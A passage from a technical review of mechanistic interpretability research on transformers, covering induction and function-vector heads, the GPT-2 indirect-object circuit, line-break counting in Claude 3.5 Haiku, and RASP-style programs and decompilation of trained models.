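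Luger and colleagues also found heads that match antonyms, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". Literal copying was common in early layers and fuzzier matching in middle layers, presumably because the residual stream there already contains features for sound and meaning. The standard induction score undercounts fuzzy heads because it counts only matching tokens. The rhyme explanation rests on attributions for one example, and the researchers don't report changing the sound features to see whether the attention shifts.

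### Function-vector heads

A few-shot prompt gives examples of a task and then a new case, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:". Copying can't produce "Lima", which isn't in the prompt. The model has to recognise the task and apply it to Peru.

Earlier work found heads whose output seems to encode the task. Averaging a head's output over many prompts for one task gives a vector. The sum of these vectors from several heads is called a function vector, and adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples. The heads that supply it are called function-vector heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

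To score a head, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average from intact prompts for that task. The score is

P(correct answer, with the replacement) − P(correct answer, without it)

averaged over tasks. For induction, they used the share of attention that a head gives to the correct token in a repeated random sequence.

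In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score didn't overlap with the top 2% by function-vector score. But the scores were related. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the reverse was also true. Removing the top induction heads can therefore remove some function-vector heads by accident. Yin and Steinhardt avoided this by keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa.

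With this control, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. The order reversed on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on this measure, although the gap between the two kinds of head shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the papers comes from their using "in-context learning" to mean different things.

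The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect. Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their causal effect on few-shot tasks (though not on the tasks used in the final test), but chose induction heads by their attention pattern on random tokens. Fuzzy induction heads may score poorly on random tokens and still help with few-shot tasks. The exclusion rule also leaves out heads that score highly on both measures, so their effect isn't counted for either group.

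As the Pythia models trained, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help heads develop a more effective mechanism, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the changing heads may perform both functions, with less of their attention going to induction over time. That doesn't easily explain why removing heads with little induction behaviour reduces performance so much. Nobody has settled this by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

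*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to models that gain layers during training and models that run some layers repeatedly. In these models and in an ordinary one, removing function-vector heads again hurt few-shot tasks more than removing induction heads did. For predicting ordinary text, the effect of removing function-vector heads levelled off, while that of removing induction heads kept growing over a context of 4,096 tokens. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually mattered more.

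### Copying statistics or recognising the source

Researchers can trace both kinds of mechanism from start to finish in a small model. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities, and the researchers varied the number of chains in training.

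One solution was an induction head that averages over all earlier matches, as in the "t" and "r" example. It works on chains the model has never seen. But in the trained model, the first MLP layer processed each pair of neighbouring states before the second attention layer matched them, so the circuit was less direct than the textbook version.

The other solution was to identify which training chain had produced the sequence and retrieve its probabilities from the weights. Gibson and colleagues call this circuit a task recognition head. The first attention layer again brings in the previous state, but the second spreads its attention widely and takes an average:

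φ = (1/n) Σ λ(s_{i−1}, s_i)

prediction = ψ(s_n, φ)

Here s_i is the state at position i, λ is the first MLP layer's encoding of a pair, and ψ is the second MLP layer, which combines the average φ with the current state. When the researchers replaced φ in a run on one chain's sequence with φ from another chain's sequence, the model predicted according to the second chain.

The encoding λ has to be non-linear because averaging simple lists of previous and current states gives the same result for "c a c a" and "c c a a", even though their pairs of states differ. In both sequences, "c" makes up two thirds of the previous states and "a" makes up two thirds of the current ones. An explanation that covered only attention would miss this non-linear step.

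Which circuit formed depended on the number of training chains. Below about 94, the model memorised them and never developed an induction head. Between about 94 and 7,000, it developed one but could later switch to memorising. Above about 7,000, it kept the induction head. The lower threshold depends on whether the model learns the induction head or memorises the chains faster. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of previous-token attention without changing the architecture, this threshold roughly doubled. Giving the second MLP layer the identity of the chain sped up memorisation and raised the threshold about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to come from the limited capacity of the residual stream and the second MLP layer.

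Induction heads may appear suddenly because previous-token attention and matching are of little use without each other, so training barely strengthens either at first. In a simplified model with only a few parameters, weak regularities in the data slowly strengthen both. Once both are strong enough, softmax sharpens the match and the loss drops quickly. The predicted timing held for a basic training method, but more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings introduced effects that the theory doesn't cover.

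The task vector φ resembles a function vector, since both summarise a task in a form researchers can move between inputs. But nobody has traced a complete circuit of this kind in a large language model. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) argues that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms and that general claims about it may not hold across settings. Even success on new chains doesn't reveal which circuit a model uses, because Gibson and colleagues' task recognition circuit also learned to predict them without any induction head, given enough training chains and a large enough φ.

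## Do larger groups of heads carry out multi-step algorithms?

An induction head needs only one other head, but a longer algorithm would need a chain of heads, each using the output of earlier ones. To establish such a chain, researchers have to show that every head in it matters and does the step they assign to it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attempted this for GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object.

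### Naming the person who gets the drink

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, discard any name that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced GPT-2's version of this method to 26 of its 144 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
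| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal a repeat |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | "to" | Read that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | Attend to names and lower their logits |
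| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Take over if the name movers are missing |

One of the negative name movers is L10H7, the copy-suppression head.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer with path patching, which changes a head's output only along one chosen route. For example, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from a sentence with three unrelated names, but only in the input to the name movers' queries. The name movers then gave more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The name movers' weights also fitted their role, since when the researchers applied these heads' OV circuits to a name, that name was among the five most promoted tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

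An S-inhibition head could steer the name movers by writing either the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate the two signals, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences with swapped or replaced names. They then measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which roughly followed

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position signal points to "John" and −1 if it points to "Mary". The name signal t is 1 for "John", −1 for "Mary" and 0 for an unrelated name. The position signal therefore counts more than twice as much as the name signal. When the position signal pointed to "Mary" but the name signal still indicated "John", the measured difference was −0.99, so the model preferred "John". GPT-2 mostly passes along a pointer to where the repeated name first appeared, rather than crossing a name off a list.

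### How complete is the circuit?

To see how much of the behaviour the 26 heads explain, Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads' outputs with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. They computed the averages separately for each sentence template, so the circuit received information about the sentence's structure without having to compute it.

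A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether performance drops equally in both. The circuit passed when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But a targeted search found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. The full model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

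Backup heads are one of them. Removing all three name movers from the full model lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to compensate in a similar way. To stop it from repeating the name "Sally" after "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3–10% of its heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention patterns.

The MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout, are a larger gap. Removing any one of them except the first left GPT-2 able to do the task, but removing all the later ones together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The later MLP layers therefore do something essential as a group that the circuit doesn't explain.

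The tests used 15 sentence templates, each with the names in both orders, and 100 single-token first names. GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This measure compares only the two names, such as "Mary" and "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on such prompts, perhaps because its measure also counts an answer as wrong when some other word is the most likely.

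Wang and colleagues used their account to predict a failure. They inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift. Both names then occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves none to choose. GPT-2 preferred the wrong name in 23% of these cases, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. This supports the account only partly, because a model that relied on repetition alone would have no basis for choosing between the names, yet GPT-2 still got 77% right. The three-step algorithm describes how GPT-2 handles one family of sentences, not how it finds indirect objects in general. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Nainani and colleagues in which the circuit also worked on variants of the prompt, but with additional connections between its parts.

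### The same heads on another task

If every task had its own circuit, a model would need a separate explanation for each task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for overlap between the circuit for the two-person task and the circuit for a task with no indirect objects. A prompt in the second task might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. The researchers used GPT-2 medium, where they found the same main steps for the two-person task.

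Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78%) mattered for both. Both circuits start by detecting a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and end with heads that copy one of the candidates. In between, the two-person task uses inhibition heads to steer the copying heads away from the wrong name. The colour task instead uses three "content gatherer" heads, which collect information about the question and steer the copying heads towards the right colour. When the researchers stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to random heads left accuracy at 49.9%.

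GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but was right only about half the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced three inhibition heads and a negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The experimenters had specified which colours were wrong, so this gain is little evidence of what the model can do. Changing the negative mover alone brought accuracy to 78.1%, because that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

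The change's effect further along the circuit is better evidence. The copying heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the answer. This is what the two-person circuit predicts, so the link between inhibition and copying also works on very different text.

Other tasks share much less. Merullo and colleagues note that an earlier circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 small has essentially no overlap with the two-person circuit. They patched only the connections between heads, so their 78% figure does not show whether the two tasks use the MLP layers in the same way.

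### Counting characters to break a line

Researchers picked the two-person task because it was convenient to study, whereas text with lines of a fixed width is common in training data, for example in code, emails and court rulings. To predict where a line ends, a model has to estimate how many characters the line already contains, how many it may contain and whether the next word still fits, all without being given the length of any token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters, and at every width Haiku predicted the line breaks well by the third line.

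**Counting.** Several first-layer heads each roughly estimate the number of characters since the last newline. Suppose a head attends to that newline for the first 4 tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the last 8 tokens. Tokens average about 4 characters, so while the head attends to the newline, its output represents about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Once the newline is out of reach, at least 12 tokens have passed, so the output represents 12 × 4 = 48. The head then adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch at other distances, so the sum of their outputs is more precise than any single output. The sum from five first-layer heads predicted the true count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and the sum from 11 heads in the first two layers reached 0.97. Even so, classifiers trained on the activations after this stage were typically off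 by about five characters.

**Comparing.** Haiku doesn't store the count as one number that grows. It stores counts along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, and the allowed width along a similar curve. A simplified version with a circle shows why this helps. Place a count of i characters at angle θi and a width of k characters at angle θk. If a head's QK circuit rotates the count by a further θε, the attention score is

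cos θ(i + ε) · cos θk + sin θ(i + ε) · sin θk = cos θ(k − i − ε)

This score is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. Gurnee and colleagues call the heads that compute it boundary heads. If i and k were plain numbers, their product would grow with both and would not peak where they match. One boundary head responds almost identically to 5 and to 17 remaining characters, but the model has several with different offsets, and their combined responses distinguish the two cases.

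Later layers decide whether to break the line by combining the number of characters remaining with the length of the likely next word. In one prompt, the line had 42 characters and a limit of 50, and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The model's activations represent the two lengths in nearly independent directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary fitted to averaged activations ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't about 91% of the time.

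Interventions supported the first two steps. Erasing the six dimensions that hold the count made predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. Substituting the activations for a different count changed whether the model broke the line after those 42 characters. The same two tests worked for the number of characters remaining. These results show that Haiku uses both quantities, but Gurnee and colleagues did not run the parts they described on their own, so they have no figure comparable to the 87% for GPT-2. They also did not determine how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines or how it treats words of more than one token.

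The researchers explain counting and comparing in terms of heads, and they did not isolate what the MLP layers add. Deciding whether the next word fits probably needs MLP layers, because some of the features involved activate only when the word is too long, and a linear operation can't produce a threshold.

This algorithm covers far more inputs than the one for two-person sentences, but it can still fail. In records of code changes, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to start counting. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@". When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, Haiku stopped predicting the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction mostly came from code. The heads have other functions, as Luger and colleagues found for the line-width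 head, and those functions can interfere with the count.

Other models may lack this skill. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the line-wrapping test to open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts newlines.

### Completing an abstract pattern

Given "cat^lamp^cat", "tree^sock^tree" and "moon^fork^", a person would continue with "moon". The words are unrelated, so the answer depends only on which positions match. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3-70B on 2,000 such prompts made of random English tokens. The examples followed either this ABA pattern or an ABB pattern, as in "cat^lamp^lamp". The model was right 95% of the time.

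Yang and colleagues propose three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol-abstraction heads act at the last word of each example. At the second "cat", they attend to the first "cat" and write its position within the example, not the word itself. The second "tree" gets the same label, "same as the first word".
2. In middle layers, symbolic-induction heads act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last words of the two examples and predict that the next word will have this label too.
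3. In later layers, retrieval heads use the predicted label to attend to "moon" and copy it.

To find the heads for the first two stages, the researchers changed a word's role while keeping the word. "Cat" comes last in both "cat^lamp^cat" and "lamp^cat^cat", but it matches the first word in one and the second word in the other. They patched activations from one prompt into the other. If a head outputs the role, patching it should switch the answer from "moon" to "fork". Patching some early heads and some middle heads had this effect at the predicted positions. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the pattern and swapped the words in the unfinished example.

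Ablation also supported each stage. When Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers as a control, they had to remove almost all the model's heads to get the same result. Random heads would have been a stricter control. Patching and ablation each used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

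The researchers call the heads necessary and sufficient. By "sufficient", they mean that patching a head moves the answer in the expected direction. They did not test whether these heads could do the task with the rest of the model switched off, so we don't know how much of the behaviour the heads explain. Patching single heads also doesn't show what the MLP layers contribute.

The labels aren't fully abstract either. The outputs of the first two kinds of head mostly reflected a word's role, but they also retained some information about the word itself. The model may therefore do better with some words than others, while a true algorithm for this task would work equally well with any word.

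Yang and colleagues also compared symbolic-induction heads with the function-vector heads from the previous section. Scores for symbolic induction correlated strongly with function-vector scores (0.82) and hardly at all with scores for ordinary induction (0.13). They conclude that symbolic-induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same, and that function vectors may come from induction over roles. But they computed the function-vector scores on the same ABA and ABB patterns, so it remains open whether the heads do anything similar for "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo".

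### Following a chain of variables

Researchers can vary every part of the input to a model trained on a single task and follow the mechanism as it forms. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs. Each program has 16 assignments, such as "b=8", "q=b" and "z=q", and ends with a query for the value of one variable. To find z, the model has to follow z to q, q to b and b to 8, and ignore other chains. The chains had one to four steps. The model answered correctly on more than 99.9% of 49,000 programs kept out of training.

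Wu and colleagues ran each program a second time with a different number in place of the 8. They then copied activations from that run into the original, one place at a time, and noted where this changed the answer to the new number. In layers 6 to 9, the number moved from line to line. One head in layer 6 was mainly responsible for carrying it from "b=8" to the "b" in "q=b". Heads in layers 7 to 9 carried it further, and three heads in layer 11 brought it to the output. The model used one head in layer 8 for both the second and the third step. The causal mask prevents these earlier lines from containing any information about the question, so the model must work out the values before it reaches the question.

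The residual stream stores numbers and variable names separately. Swapping only the 10 directions that best predicted the number had the intended effect in 92% of cases, and swapping the 26 directions that best predicted the variable name did so in 87%.

But the model doesn't always follow the chain. Early in training, it learned to answer with the number on the first line. This often worked, because the procedure that generated the programs tended to put the starting values of long chains near the top. Together with a similar rule for the second line, this shortcut brought accuracy to 56%. The trained model still uses the first-line shortcut. When the answer to a longer chain is on line 1, an early layer copies the number straight to the end of the program, and the chain-following heads override the shortcut only when it would fail. The 99.9% accuracy therefore comes partly from the general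 method of following the chain and partly from a shortcut for one special case.

The explanation is weakest for four-step chains, since the patching signal disappeared after the second step. The tests included no chains longer than four steps, so they don't show whether the method works beyond the lengths in training. If each step needs a later layer, a 12-layer model will run out of layers on long chains. Wu and colleagues patched the residual stream and the heads but did not examine the MLP layers separately.

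### Applying a new function to new symbols

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) studies a small transformer that must infer a function from an example and apply it to other symbols. Its encoder reads the whole prompt in both directions, and its decoder writes the answer. For instance, the prompt might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, give the example "B S D = pink blue pink", and ask for "A S B". The function S must output the colors of the third, first and third symbols, so the answer is "blue red blue".

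The circuit has three steps. First, one set of heads labels each colour in the example's output with the position of its symbol, giving 3, 1, 3. Second, another set labels red and blue with the positions of A and B in the question, 1 and 3. Third, a decoder head reads the first set of labels in order, and an output head attends to the colour with the matching position. For the first three tokens of an answer, the output head gave the right colour the most attention more than 90% of the time.

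To test whether the model relies on these positions, Tang and colleagues swapped the positions of A and B in the information that feeds the output head's keys. The head's attention moved from red to blue, as predicted, while random shuffles had no such systematic effect. Accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, because two similar heads also contribute to the answer. They found nearly the same circuit in a second model with more layers, fewer heads per layer and longer functions, which had an accuracy of 96%.

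The model could handle combinations of colours and functions that were not in its training data, but only in one format. Accuracy fell to chance when the order changed from "A S B" to "S A B", because the heads treat whatever symbol is in the second position as a function.

Tang and colleagues left the MLP layers out of their analysis, saying that Wang and colleagues had shown them to be less relevant for such tasks. But Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 failed when they removed all the MLP layers after the first. In this circuit, too, the MLP layers may do work that is not included in the three steps. For example, the model has to compare the absolute positions of two symbols to find their relative order, and nobody has shown exactly how it does so.

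### Training models to have smaller circuits

Backup heads and shared jobs make circuits hard to isolate in ordinary models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this by forcing most of a model's weights to zero during training. They then pruned the model down to the parts it needed for each of several simple tasks. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well.

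The circuits were also necessary for the task. When the researchers ablated only the circuit, performance dropped severely, so the rest of the model could not fully take over. Gao and colleagues could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections, so the share of behaviour it explains is partly their choice. It is therefore more useful to compare the sizes of circuits at a given accuracy.

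*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually in one of the OpenAI models, which writes code, and in a sparse model trained on simple stories. This was far less common in dense models.

A readable sparse model doesn't explain a dense one that already exists. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with bridges, which are linear maps that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. Text prediction still worked well when some layers came from one model and some from the other. This shows that the two models' activations carry similar information at matching depths, but the models could still compute that information by different steps.

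## Do trained transformers contain short programs?

A circuit identifies the components that matter for one family of prompts. A program is more general because it describes what happens to any input of the right kind, whatever its length. To ask whether a trained transformer contains a program, researchers need a programming language whose operations a transformer can all perform.

### A language that mirrors the layers

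In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence as long as the input, much as a transformer keeps one vector per position. The program starts with the tokens and their position numbers and builds new sequences from them.

An element-wise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP layer does. A RASP program moves information between positions with select and aggregate, which together mirror an attention head. Select compares every position's query with every position's key and returns a table of true and false values that marks which positions each position reads from. The table corresponds to the attention pattern that the QK circuit produces. Aggregate then averages a sequence over the selected positions,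 as a head averages its values. RASP has no loops that run longer for longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

The program below finds the most frequent letter in "banana". It uses selector_width, which counts the positions a select operation picks. Weiss and colleagues implement this count with a start marker as the reference, as in the counting rules described earlier.

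| Line of the program | Layer it mirrors | Result on "banana" |
|---|---|---|
| same = select(tokens, tokens, ==) | Attention 1, pattern | Each letter selects its own copies |
| count = selector_width(same) | Attention 1, output | 1, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| ahead = selector_width(select(count, count, >)) | Attention 2 | 5, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0 |
| best = (ahead == 0) | MLP | F, T, F, T, F, T |
| answer = aggregate(select(best, True, ==), tokens) | Attention 3 | a, a, a, a, a, a |

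The third line counts the positions whose letter is more frequent than the letter at the current position. No letter is more frequent than "a", so the last line reads only from the three positions that hold "a". Each attention step depends on the result of the previous one, so the program needs three attention layers.

A RASP program therefore sets an upper limit on the layers and heads that a task requires. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted size on eight tasks, and most reached an accuracy of at least 99.5%. With one layer fewer, average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1% at reversing a string, but only from 99.8% to 99.0% at sorting. The smaller sorting models seem to have counted how often each token occurs, which takes a single layer and works because the alphabet is limited. Even at full size, training did not always find the program that the researchers had written.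 For reversing a string, the second layer's attention matched their program, but the first layer computed the string's length differently.

### Compiled weights and restricted models

Researchers can make a transformer that certainly contains a program by compiling the program into its weights. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues (2023), does this for programs written in RASP. ALTA (Shaw and colleagues, 2024), a related language and compiler, also allows loops by running the same layers repeatedly. Compiled models are useful for testing interpretability tools because researchers know the right explanation in advance. But nobody trained these weights, so they show only that a transformer can contain the program.

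In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained a modified transformer whose variables and attention choices are discrete, which let them convert the trained model into Python. Training chooses the program, but the architecture allows only solutions that can be written as programs. An ordinary transformer has no such restriction and might solve the same task in a way that nobody can read.

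### Short programs and longer inputs

If a transformer trained on short inputs has learned a program that works at every length, it should stay correct on longer inputs. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at all lengths, if the solution is a short program in a restricted language called RASP-L, and if the training data rules out any shorter program that would fail on longer inputs.

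RASP-L excludes operations that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. It limits numbers to small integers and lets a program compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but not do other arithmetic on positions. For example, a program cannot halve a position number to find the middle of the input.

Zhou and colleagues found short programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent token, sorting, and copying a string without repeated tokens. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on all four. A model trained to count through sequences of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect at 100. The researchers found no simple program for addition, copying with repeated tokens, or parity, which asks whether a string contains an even number of 1s, and transformers failed to generalise on these three tasks. On addition and parity, they did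 no better than chance when inputs were only five tokens longer than in training.

Earlier work had shown that some of these tasks were hard, so the match could partly reflect hindsight. Zhou and colleagues' attempts to make hard tasks easier are better evidence. They labelled the digits in addition problems and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became "a5b4 + a3b7" and "b1a9". The labels remove the need for arithmetic on positions, and the reversed order lets the model compute each carry from the digit it has just written. Once training included numbers of more than 40 digits, most runs could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole sum. Labels alone did not achieve this. With the answer in the usual order, the program is much longer, and the models generalised to long carries only after training on many more of them.

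Writing out intermediate steps helped with parity for the same reason, since it let the model update a running result one bit at a time. But accuracy fell when models had to list each token's frequency before naming the most frequent one. That format looks natural to a person but needs a longer RASP-L program.

The conjecture has two weaknesses. The shortest program for a task is probably impractical to find, so a task may look hard only because nobody has found a short program for it. The conjecture is also only about behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues said they were not claiming that the trained weights resemble the program.

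### A version that allows proofs

A counting language called C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, addresses part of the problem with finding programs. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that have some property, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true and false values. To check whether brackets balance, it can compute

opens(i) = number of "(" up to position i

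closes(i) = number of ")" up to position i

errors(i) = number of positions j ≤ i where closes(j) > opens(j)

and accept the string if, at the end, opens equals closes and errors is zero. Because the language has an exact definition, researchers can prove that some tasks have no program in it. Parity is one of them, since comparing counts does not reveal whether a count is even.

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each n, the learner considers all transformers that can read n tokens and are correct on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and picks one with nearly the lowest complexity score. The score rises with the number of layers and heads, the size and precision of the weights, and the amount of position-based attention between distant tokens. If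 the task has a C-RASP program, which may also refer to nearby positions and to repeating patterns of positions, then once n is large enough, every transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens. This is because a limited score allows only finitely many algorithms, and once n is large enough, each wrong one makes a mistake on some input of up to n/2 tokens.

They also proved that no such program can copy arbitrary strings. For an input of length 2N, all the information the program uses from the first half to process the second must fit into a few counts and averages. These take a number of bits proportional to log N, far fewer than an arbitrary string of length N requires.

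Ordinary training uses only a sample of inputs and does not minimise this particular score, and the theorem does not give the required size of n. The predictions still held in experiments. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Of 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise), 13 had C-RASP programs. Transformers generalised on those 13 and failed on the other four, for which the researchers had proved that no such program exists.

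Later work has extended these predictions. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient test for whether a regular language has a C-RASP program, and the test's results again strongly predicted which models generalised. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) uses the theory to predict failure on any task that contains parity or "flip-flop", where a model must recall the last value written despite irrelevant tokens in between. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying what transformers of this kind can do. However, the guarantees still assume an idealised learner.

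All of these experiments compare inputs with outputs. A model that generalises could still be using something other than the predicted program.

### Translating a trained transformer exactly

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) looked for the program in the weights. Their method applies to ordinary transformers with the GPT-2 design. It first rewrites the whole model as a program in D-RASP, a new dialect of RASP, and then removes as much of it as possible.

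D-RASP replaces the true-or-false table of RASP with scores and a softmax, so that one program can reproduce a real head. Let t_i be a list with a 1 for the token at position i and zeros elsewhere, and let p_i do the same for the position number. The residual stream starts as E t_i + P p_i, where E and P are the model's embedding matrices. A first-layer head's attention score is therefore

(E t_i + P p_i)ᵀ W_QᵀW_K (E t_j + P p_j)

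Multiplying this out gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one select line. The token–token line contains the matrix EᵀW_QᵀW_K E, a table that scores every token against every other. Elhage and colleagues found skip-trigrams in tables like this. The head's output becomes two aggregate lines, one averaging tokens and the other positions. An MLP layer becomes an element-wise line that contains the original MLP.

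Later layers can use everything that earlier ones output, so the program grows very fast. In a model with four heads per layer, each variable can pass through any one of the four heads or skip them all, and then pass through the MLP layer or skip it, so each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. A four-layer model starts with 2 variables and has 2,000 by its last layer, where each head compares all 2,000 as queries with all 2,000 as keys. These comparisons take up 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, of the complete program's 16,201,616 lines.

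The translation is exact only under one assumption. Between layers, a transformer rescales each vector by dividing it by the spread of its own entries, a step called layer normalisation. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, the terms no longer separate. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed number can replace the divisor with little effect on the model's output:

(x − mean) / spread · γ + β → (x − mean) · γ′ + β

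γ and β are the original learned parameters, and γ′ is the replacement. They cite evidence that language models can learn to work without the varying divisor after some further training. In their own small models the assumption often held, and most of the failures happened because it did not.

### Cutting the program down

To remove unnecessary lines, the researchers put a trainable gate on each connection in the model, similar to the gates Voita and colleagues had used to prune heads. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant, and training rewarded outputs close to the original model's. The researchers pruned connections between whole components before splitting the remaining connections into separate paths and query–key pairs, so they never had to write out all 16 million lines.

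They then tried to replace the remaining matrices and MLP operations with primitives, which are simple operations from a prepared library. For example, one primitive matches identical tokens, and another selects the previous position. Where no primitive worked, they simplified a matrix by pushing its entries towards zero and whole numbers. For an MLP operation, they inspected which inputs led to which outputs.

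A program passed if, on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens, it matched the original model's predictions, right or wrong, at every position that had counted in training. Huang and colleagues selected the shortest program that passed.

Pruning reduced the program for finding the most frequent letter from 16,201,616 lines to 3. Bakalova (2026) explains it in a blog post with the same title as the paper. The program's first line averages all the tokens so far. With a start marker before it and a separator after it, "banana" makes eight tokens, of which 3/8 are "a", 2/8 are "n" and 1/8 are "b". The second line uses the letters' shares as scores for the next token and ignores the markers. The third applies softmax, which gives "a" the highest probability. This is simpler than the RASP program for "banana" above because it needs only one attention step. A one-layer model led to the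 same three lines, as did all ten models trained from different random starting points.

### Which models could be decompiled

For each task, Huang and colleagues trained models with different sizes and training settings on inputs of up to 50 tokens, and kept the one that generalised best. On 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, that model was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. They could decompile all eight of these models, but not the three for parity, binary addition and copying with repeated tokens.

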